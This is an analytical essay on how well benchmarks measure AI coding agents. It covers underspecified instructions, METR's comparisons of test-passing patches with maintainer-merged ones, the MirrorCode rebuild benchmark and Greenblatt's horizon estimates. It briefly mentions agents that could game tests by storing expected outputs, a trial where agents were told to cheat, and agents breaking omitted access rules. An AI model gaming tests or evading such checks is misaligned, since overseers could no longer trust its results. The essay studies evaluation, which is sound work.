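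Removing the detail lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate by at most about 27 percentage points. The model solved 39.6% of the problems when it had to ask a simulated user for the missing details. That was about 80% of its rate with the full reports, so its full-report rate was about 50%. Asking questions improved no model's rate by more than 74%, so Claude Sonnet 3.5 must have solved at least 23% from the summaries alone. A short bug report probably has a smaller effect in practice, because the full condition also included the developers' discussion of the problem, and real reports that lack detail usually contain more error messages and code than these summaries did.

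### Lack of ability or lack of information

An agent may fail on a reduced instruction because it isn't good enough at working out what the user needs, or because nobody could have worked it out. A professional who received the spreadsheet task without the colour would probably choose the wrong colour too. That failure doesn't measure the agent's ability, but it matters to someone deciding how much detail to write down.

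The basic control is to run the agent with the full instruction as well. If it succeeds with the full instruction and fails with the reduced one, it can do the task when told what the task is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reused 84 of Pu and colleagues' reduced instructions. On the MCP-Atlas tasks with missing constraints, agents passed only 12% of the time with or without the constraints, so the control showed that something other than the missing detail was stopping them.

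This control can't show whether the missing detail was guessable. To test this, Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each reduced instruction. They classed a case as critical to the outcome if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. In the final MCP-Atlas runs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 14% of the critical cases, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones. When it could ask about the missing details, its pass rate on the critical cases rose to 70%, which suggests that it mainly lacked information.

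A success usually means that the agent could recover the missing detail, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the detail was unguessable, because a better agent might have found it. An agent can also fail because the success criterion still matches the original instruction. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent can do exactly what it was told and still fail. Pu and colleagues used a language model to find and discard such cases, which made up 18 of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

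Something similar may explain the zero in Huang and colleagues' results. When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished the task as often as before but broke an omitted rule in every finished run. Some of these rules concern access to protected information, which a cautious person might have left alone without being told. But all 20 combinations of model and scaffold scored zero, most likely because the rules were very hard to guess.

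Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by making every missing requirement discoverable. In their running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The owner doesn't know that most timed-out payments have already gone through, so the obvious solution charges customers twice. The payment records show this. They built 64 software and research tasks like this one, each with five requirements that a program checks. The reduced instruction covers at most two of the five. Human experts checked that the evidence in each project was enough to infer every requirement.

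Eight leading models still lost between 53 and 67 points of success compared with the full instruction, with GPT-5.6 Sol losing the least. In most of the failed runs, the agents used the evidence poorly. Some fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it, some never opened the record that mattered, and others ignored evidence that their own test runs had printed. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than follow it literally raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points, but they still did worse than with full instructions.

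This is the best evidence that agents have a real weakness here and don't just lack information, but the size of the loss is hard to interpret. Success requires meeting all five requirements, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of discovering each one would find all five only 33% of the time. The experts also knew the requirements when they judged whether the evidence was sufficient, which makes clues easier to spot. It would be more direct to give the reduced instruction to skilled people who haven't seen the full one. If they met most of the requirements, the agents' loss would clearly reflect a lack of ability. GDPval's comparison with professionals doesn't settle this, because the experts who wrote the tasks knew their full context.

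In these experiments, success rates fell by much more than the 8 points that Kwa and colleagues associated with each extra messiness factor, but most of the experimenters deliberately removed details that the agent would need.

### Whether agents notice the gap and ask

Agents often don't ask about an unclear assignment, though a person usually would. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full report or a summary and told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. Stronger encouragement to ask cut Claude Sonnet 4's share of missed summaries to 18%, and it rarely asked about full reports. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports, so its questions didn't show that it had noticed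 missing information.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask questions and how much asking helps them. In Pu and colleagues' experiments on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its rate with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs, and its pass rate did not rise. Averaged over the models, asking questions recovered a little over half of the loss from removing detail on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany.

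When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. The simulated user was unusually helpful, because it always answered and knew which files needed changing, which many people who report a bug would not know.

Answering questions also takes the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting next to it and waiting for questions, or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The extra 142 questions raised its average partial score by about 9 points.

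Asking questions helps least when an agent doesn't know that it is missing something. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if someone had answered their agents' questions, by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full version of the task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints. An agent that receives no goal has an obvious reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the task without suspecting that it exists. These estimates assume that the answer restores all of the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

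The second assumption is optimistic if the question comes late. Gulati and colleagues stopped agents from asking and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the run. When the goal was missing on MCP-Atlas tasks, agents passed 78% of the time if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% if it never arrived. On a 20-step task, the agent would need to learn the goal by about the second step to get most of the benefit. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring.

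In a separate test, agents could ask questions freely. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Most of these questions would come too late to make up for a missing goal.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint of a task is worse than never asking, but their results on programming tasks contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned about a missing constraint nine tenths of the way through passed 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned about it. Each MCP-Atlas curve is based on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact point at which asking stops being worthwhile is uncertain.

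## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In shared software projects, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, and the maintainers responsible for the project's code merge it or ask for improvements. Most coding benchmarks skip this step and count a change as a success if it passes a set of tests. The experiments on incomplete instructions varied the prompts but kept the same grader. In three studies, METR instead had people grade agents' code. In two of these, a program also graded the same code, so the two grades can be compared.

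### Five issues in METR's own code

The smallest study is an appendix to the original time-horizon work. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five recent issues from an internal METR repository, usually five times each. They kept issues that would be hard to grade automatically. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they treated it as two tasks. Maintainers scored each solution from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to merge).

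| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

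The maintainers' times are a poor guide to which tasks the models could do. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, but the models failed in all 30 runs. With the slope from the earlier examples, the time-horizon formula gives o1 an 85% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 32% chance on a 93-minute one. All eight of o1's attempts failed, so the prediction from the contractor's time was closer but still too high.

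Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools or had forgotten a statistical technique. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

Kwa and colleagues also timed the grading, which took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per solution and contractors 8. For a job that a maintainer can do in five minutes, reviewing an agent's attempts at 3.5 minutes each saves time only if more than 70% of them are usable. Easy issues were quicker to review, so the real threshold is probably lower. The study didn't also grade these solutions automatically, so it can't show whether tests would have accepted more of them than the maintainers did.

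### Eighteen tasks with hidden tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 directly compares passing tests with being acceptable to maintainers, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests that the original developer had written for each one.

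The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then picked one run per task at random, reviewed 15 of the 18, and judged that none was mergeable as submitted. The reviewers checked each patch (the set of changes to the code) for five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
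| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these defects, and three patches had all five. Apart from errors in the core function, the defects were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed, so the tests gave little information about the rest of the work.

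However, only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable patch about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that some test-passing code is unusable as submitted, but the sample is too small to estimate how much.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes per patch, on average, to make the 15 patches mergeable. The four that passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do a whole task. These are rough estimates by people who were not the projects' maintainers.

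In one task the agent had to cut a section out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters made up of several codes. Its function passed 26 thorough tests and behaved the same as the human version. But it repeated checks that the project didn't need, ignored an existing function that would have done part of the job, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. Repairs would take an estimated 15 minutes. In another task the agent's code ignored custom rules that a user might have set, and it failed two tests. Its estimated repair time was 20 minutes. A third patch, a function that applies an operation to every item in a list, had the right core behaviour but needed an estimated 30 minutes of repairs. A patch that fails a test may therefore be closer to completion than one with no functional error.

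The prompt instructed the agent to run the project's formatting checks, which gave it a way to avoid some of these defects, but three of the four test-passing patches still had formatting or type errors. The prompt didn't mention documentation, so the agent had to infer the project's standard from the surrounding code.

The tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR suggests that this kind of repair work helps explain the surprising slowdown. It also warns that both projects have unusually high standards, that it selected tasks with many good tests, and that the agent had only basic tools. An agent might do better on a small private project that doesn't require full documentation.

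### Maintainers and SWE-bench patches

In March 2026, METR repeated the comparison with real maintainers and many more patches. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (a testing tool), reviewed 296 patches by agents. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's automatic grader had passed 265 of them, and the 31 it had failed were included to check the grader. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

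The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a normal pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect because maintainers can sometimes recognise an agent's style or remember a human patch that their project merged years ago. The maintainers saw several patches for the same problem, in separate waves, and did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient in later ones.

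The automated checks that usually run on a pull request were unavailable in this review, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

To allow for inconsistent reviewers, METR also submitted 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every merge rate by that figure:

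corrected merge rate = merge rate ÷ 0.68

Based on the counts for the five models, about 57% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 22%, or about 32% after the correction. METR estimates the average gap between the pass rate and the merge rate at 24.2 percentage points with the correction (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points without it. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

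The correction assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. They accepted about 39% of the test-passing patches, which the correction raises to 57%. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the true share of good patches would be 50%, since 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.39. The 68% acceptance rate for good patches is itself uncertain, because it comes from 47 patches. That sample is compatible with rates from about 55% to 81%, which puts the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. There is little doubt that a gap exists, and it also appears in each project separately, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

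METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. If good code often fails the tests, this assumption makes maintainers look stricter than they are. The 31 failing patches covered 27 problems, and maintainers accepted a failing patch on only one of them. The sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, but adjusting for this error rate hardly changes the results.

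Some rejected patches had real faults that the tests missed. A patch may fail to fix the reported problem, or may fix it but break something else. In other cases the code worked, but the maintainer objected to its style or its departure from project standards. Better tests would catch the faults but would not resolve most disagreements about style.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its test-passing patches. Claude Opus 4's gains were mostly patches that would have failed the tests before and now had only quality problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

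METR also fitted 50% time horizons to both sets of grades, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each problem takes a person:

| Model | Horizon with automatic grader | Horizon with maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

A 24-point gap in success rates becomes a much larger ratio between time horizons, because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. The horizons based on maintainers' decisions are less reliable than they look, because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

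### How far reviewers agree

In the March 2026 study, maintainers rejected 32% of the code that projects had already merged, while in the internal repository test the scores of different maintainers had a correlation of 88 to 91%. Both results can be true because the internal test covered a wider range of quality. Many of its solutions were hopeless and a few were excellent, and reviewers easily agree on such cases. Nearly all the patches in the March 2026 study had passed the tests, so the maintainers had to separate fairly good code from code that was good enough.

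The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored 80% or more. So reviewers seem to agree fairly well on how close a patch is, but less well on whether its remaining flaws justify sending it back. For example, two reviewers might rate a patch 85% and 95% complete and disagree on whether to merge it.

METR tested whether this explains the gap by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it above 80%. The agents' scores were still about half of what the automatic grader gave them.

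The 68% compares a maintainer's decision now with the project's decision years ago, and the standards may have changed in between. It doesn't directly measure agreement between two reviewers, because even in scikit-learn, the only project with two maintainers in the study, each patch went to one of them. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally consult.

Outsiders agree less, as the contractors' scores in the internal test showed, and the August 2025 reviewers were also outsiders. Their reports of missing documentation are hard to dispute, but their judgments about whether code is verbose or brittle deserve less weight than a maintainer's.

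### Whether the gap is growing

If agents improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, benchmark trends exaggerate their progress as well as their current performance. METR found some evidence of slower improvement. The corrected merge rate rose more slowly than the automatic pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

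The finding is fragile. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test pass rate. The comparison of time horizons was noisier, and METR considers the evidence for a slower trend weak.

The blog Entropic Thoughts went further, concluding from the same merge rates that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the rates by Brier score, a measure of squared prediction error where lower is better. A constant rate scored 0.0100, a constant rate with one jump 0.0117, and a gentle upward slope 0.0129.

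That is too much to infer from five models. A straight line can always fit points at least as closely as a constant, so the scores presumably come from predicting points left out of the fit. With so few points, leaving one out can change the line's slope considerably, and a constant will often predict better even if there is a real upward trend. The merge rates are compatible with either no progress or slow progress after early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, had the longest horizon by the maintainers' standard.

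### A changed grader and changed feedback

In the 2025 and 2026 comparisons, as in the earlier sales script example, different graders scored the same work. The gap between their scores therefore measures how far automatic scoring overstates usable success. It does not show that agents fail because they lack feedback while they work.

To test whether a maintainer's feedback improves agents' patches, researchers could give one group of agents a maintainer's comments on a first draft, give a second group none, and have the same maintainers grade both groups' final patches. Since the graders would be the same, any difference would come from the feedback. Even with excellent tests to run as it works, including tests it writes itself, an agent might produce code that no maintainer wants, because the tests only cover what the code does.

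METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise after review, while human developers usually revise their code in response to comments. It therefore doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The human patches were already final when the study began, so measuring an agent's single attempt against them is not a fair comparison of people and AI.

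Once an agent can act on a maintainer's comment, the comment becomes mid-task feedback. A reminder that documentation is missing might take a few seconds to write, but the August 2025 patches each had at least three kinds of defect, and someone has to find them all. METR proposes measuring the time needed to reach a finished patch, including review and revision. That would be closer to what an employer pays for than the test result or the maintainer's judgment of a first attempt.

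The gap may have several causes, which these studies can't separate. The agents may not have known the projects' standards, a problem similar to the missing constraints in the experiments on instructions. Or they may have known the standards and judged their own code badly. METR raises a third possibility, that training with automatic rewards has made models better at work that a program can score than at other work. If language models can judge code quality well enough to supply a training signal, the gap may close without changing how agents get feedback while working.

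### Newer models

The newest model in the March 2026 study dates from September 2025. METR's research notes up to late September 2026 list no later study with live maintainers. The closest work is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had more than 20 maintainers build 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects and write down what would make a solution mergeable. Tests and language models then check solutions against those criteria. A solution that misses any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score for tests, style, scope and similar qualities.

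One task asked for a new function to print warnings throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same output either way. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

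Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model that Lu and colleagues tested. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If the same model setting produced all three figures, Opus scored about 87% on the easiest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

These scores don't replicate METR's result, because no maintainer reads the patches and the tasks are deliberately hard. The task descriptions are also about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, although each prompt adds the project's rules on testing and formatting. Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the benchmark, so its claim that the benchmark has far fewer grading errors than others needs an independent check. Still, the low scores make it unlikely that agents had learned to meet maintainers' standards on difficult work by June 2026. But Lu and colleagues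 don't report how many of the same patches would have passed ordinary tests, so these results don't show whether the gap has narrowed since METR measured it.

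## Large programming tasks an agent can check for itself

In some programming tasks, an agent can check at any moment and with almost no effort whether its code is right, whereas a maintainer's standards are hard for it to check while it works. On a few of these tasks, agents have finished work that would probably take a person weeks.

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark to find the largest software project an agent can complete alone. METR helped fund the work. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results in April 2026, and Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June.

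Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* covers 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. In each task, the agent has to write a new version of one of these programs without seeing the original source code.

The agent can run the original program with any input and see what it prints. It also has the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool from Epoch AI that scores its code on those tests without ending the session. In the sales script example, the equivalent would be a correct script that the agent could run on any file but not read. If it were unsure how to treat a repeated order number, it could run that script on a file containing one and look at the result.

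The new program passes a test only if its output and error messages match the original's exactly. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of them from the agent. Otherwise, an agent could pass by storing every test's expected output in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't call the original. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

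Few of METR's sixteen messiness factors apply to such a task. The agent can check every step, the original program determines what counts as correct, and the only harm from a wrong guess is the time it takes to fix.

The agents also had far larger budgets than usual. Many programming benchmarks limit a run to between $1 and $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. The leaderboard now limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

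### The gotree case and the overall scores

The bioinformatics toolkit gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

At 40 hours a week, the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks comes to 80 to 680 hours of human work. The agent was therefore 6 to 49 times faster and cost about 40 cents to $3 for each hour of human work it replaced. These figures are rough because they are based on an estimate rather than a human baseline.

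The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Epoch AI describes these versions as near-perfect but doesn't count gotree as solved, because its rule requires a program to pass every test. The strict rule makes sense for a program that has to replace another, because users may depend on the unusual cases. But it also means that a program with one small fault counts as unsolved, just like one that barely works.

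Epoch AI's main example is gotree, but the overall results are more mixed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports launch scores of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

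Ten of the 25 programs are small. If Claude Opus 4.7 solved all ten and every program counted equally, it solved only 4 of the other 15. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%, so progress has been fast. All three models are older than the best models of late 2026, so agents can probably do better now. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different budgets, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from June.

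### Greenblatt's estimate of a twentyfold gap

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, knew of some of these results before they were published. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he discussed programming tasks that an agent can verify easily and cheaply and that don't need ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimated that agents' 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, and thought that a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4.

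For an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, a factor of 4 gives 48 hours, or just over a working week. A factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, and a factor of 100 gives about seven months of full-time work.

These figures are one researcher's estimates. Greenblatt based them on his own trials and on demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. METR, by contrast, fits a curve to a set of timed tasks. Greenblatt's estimate of the horizon as of March 2026 ranged from one month to several years.

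In two of Greenblatt's trials, agents worked on programming projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each, and completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going or to clean up their low-quality code. In another trial, agents tried to improve an AI research system that was already well optimised. The results were again easy to check, but further gains depended on good ideas, and the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. This suggests that easy checking isn't enough when a task also needs ideas. But Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates of the agents' progress.

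He also expects agents to be much less reliable than one might assume from their 50% horizon. For the end of 2026, he forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. With the slope used in earlier examples (β = 0.86), the 90% horizon would be about 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon. His forecast implies a wider gap. For example, a 2,000-hour working year is 83 times as long as three eight-hour days. Greenblatt thinks most of this unreliability comes from differences between tasks rather than random failures on a given task.

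### How an agent uses tests to correct itself

Greenblatt attributes the long horizons mainly to a simple way of working:

1. The agent writes a set of tests for the finished program, unless it already has one.
2. It writes a first version and runs the tests.
3. It looks at what failed, changes the code, and runs the tests again to see whether the change helped and whether it broke anything else.
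4. It repeats this for as long as its budget allows.
5. Along the way, the same agent or a different one improves the tests, because the agent can't correct a mistake that no test detects.

An agent that works this way doesn't need good judgement at every step. If it misunderstands the documentation, a test fails and it can try something else. On many other tasks, agents make similar mistakes but have trouble recognising them.

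The method works only if small changes can gradually improve the program and good tests are fairly easy to write and quick to run. The time each test takes limits how many corrections the agent can make. If a check takes a minute, an agent can make several hundred corrections in the 14 hours that gotree took, but if each check requires a six-hour experiment, it can make two. Greenblatt says that programs that run on many machines at once and programs built around difficult algorithms are harder to improve step by step.

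He also argues that horizons on easy-to-verify tasks should grow faster and faster. An agent that could notice and repair all of its mistakes could complete tasks of any length, so each doubling of the horizon should eventually be easier than the last. He thinks agents have already reached this stage on these tasks. In the MirrorCode results from June, however, agents with large budgets still failed on every large program. Those agents could usually see that some tests were failing, so noticing a mistake evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can repair it.

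### Checking during the work or reward during training

Easy verification also helps when the agent is being trained. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that any task a program can grade can also be used as a training environment. Developers already train models heavily on such tasks. A benchmark that avoids overstating real-world ability would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is difficult. The AI researcher Jason Wei similarly claimed in 2025 that the tasks easiest to verify are also the easiest to train on.

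Epoch AI has published 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs, each in versions for six programming languages, so developers could train on 132 tasks. They could also make more, since any open-source command-line program can supply its own correct answers. Epoch AI keeps the other three programs private. If future models do much better on the published programs than on private ones of similar difficulty, a likely reason would be that they were trained on the benchmark.

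Greenblatt's hierarchy of tasks helps to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of checking during the work. He lists three levels without giving examples, so the tasks in the last column are only illustrations:

| Level | Automatic reward in training | Easy checking by the agent | A task that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to verify | Yes | Yes | Rebuilding gotree |
| Easy to score, but not for the agent itself | Yes | No | Guessing a hidden function with few queries |
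| Harder to check | Difficult | Difficult | Deciding whether a test for deception measures deception |

Tasks on the top two levels can both supply a training signal, but the agent can check its own work only on the top level. A large gap between these levels would suggest that mid-task feedback matters a great deal, while a large gap between the middle and bottom levels would suggest that the training signal does. Greenblatt's impression is that the first gap is much larger, which suggests that mid-task feedback matters more.

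That impression isn't a measurement, and training may explain part of the gap between the top two levels. Developers could train on tasks at both levels, but they may have trained much more on the top one because tests for ordinary programs are so easy to obtain. The two benefits may also depend on each other. A model that has often been rewarded for fixing failed tests may have learned to use tests well, and another model might gain little from the same tests. Greenblatt thinks both benefits are important and says he had previously failed to take proper account of their combined effect.

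Taking away an agent's checks would help separate the two benefits, but this is harder on MirrorCode. Documentation rarely covers every detail of a program's behaviour, so agents without access to the original program would lose information about what to build as well as a way to check their work. To remove only the checks, researchers would have to write documentation detailed enough to replace the original, or let agents see examples of its output without being able to run their own code.

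### Memorised source code

Agents may partly be remembering these programs rather than building them, because MirrorCode's targets are open-source and a model may have seen the source code during training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the results but may have contributed.

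Agents succeeded on some programs they hadn't memorised, which suggests that success didn't depend on remembering the code. But a test for memorised code may miss partial memories. A model that can't recite a program's code may still remember how its parts fit together, which would save a lot of work.

Comparing scores across programming languages might offer another test for memorisation. Most leaderboard tasks require one version in Go and one in Ada, which has much less public code. Remembered Go code would help less with the Ada version, so a much lower score in Ada might suggest memorisation. But the drop would be hard to interpret, because models are probably worse at Ada anyway.

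In one of Greenblatt's trials, the agents came close to matching a large commercial program in some respects and may have beaten it. Greenblatt doesn't name the program, but it is closed-source, so its code was presumably not in the training data. The agents' version still had bugs and lacked some features.

### The choice of tasks in METR's suite

The factor of 20 also depends on which tasks METR chose. In his January post for METR, Kwa explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that its selection may still be biased. If METR's tasks are unusually hard for agents given their length, agents would have longer horizons on ordinary programming tasks even without better checks.

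Greenblatt also considered whether METR's scaffold limits the agents' performance. A scaffold that made them write tests and work through the failures might raise their scores. He expects this to make a moderate difference but thinks most of the gap comes from the tasks themselves, including how easy they are to check and how easily an agent can improve a solution in small steps. He also thinks many of METR's remaining unsolved tasks aren't typical programming work.

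Time horizons often differ greatly between kinds of task, and some of these differences have causes other than how easily an agent can check its work. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, for reasons such as poor perception. Greenblatt's comparison also predates METR's tests of November 2026, which use longer tasks that require more judgement.

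### Work that splits into small parts

Another explanation is that large programs of this kind consist of many small tasks. One reply to Greenblatt's post proposed measuring a task by the shortest time each person could spend on it if a very large team completed it by repeatedly handing it over to newcomers. To rebuild a program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original program to see the correct behaviour, change the code, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. By this measure, a project that takes one person a year might be only a few days long.

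A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch announcement made a similar point about MirrorCode, describing its programs as collections of standard functions with little overall structure. The reader found 56% unimpressive under such favourable conditions.

The numbers for gotree fit this explanation. It has 40 commands and would take a person an estimated 80 to 680 hours, or 2 to 17 hours per command on average, which is much closer to the length of METR's tasks. The commands share some code, so the work wouldn't divide this neatly.

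Splitting a project into parts isn't enough by itself, though. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each command right. Without checks, its chance of getting all 40 right is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. With a reliable test and up to five independent attempts per command, its chance rises to 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97% for each command and about 99% for all 40. The independence assumption is optimistic, because Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. An agent that fails once is therefore likely to fail again unless it learns something useful from the failed test. The two explanations are still hard to separate, because small parts are easier to check, and checks stop errors in one part from ruining the whole.

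Greenblatt broadly accepted the point and agreed that the length might be only a few days under the new definition. He replied that he had assumed budgets no larger than the cost of the human work, and that an agent that could handle week-long parts might still speed up AI research a great deal. Both sides would therefore expect agents to rebuild large programs, but they differ on whether that would be good evidence about projects that are hard to divide. If splitting is the main reason for success, agents should do much worse on a months-long project in which one person has to understand the whole.

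Two later demonstrations also involved large numbers of agents. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that a team of 1,000 agents fully formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they rewrote a known proof in a language in which a program can check every step. TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer* describes a prototype operating system that more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed over eight days. Both results come from Anthropic, which developed the model. The proof is the stronger evidence, because a program can check that it is complete, whereas a prototype that starts up and runs may still have many faults.

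### Programs that pass their tests but miss the specification

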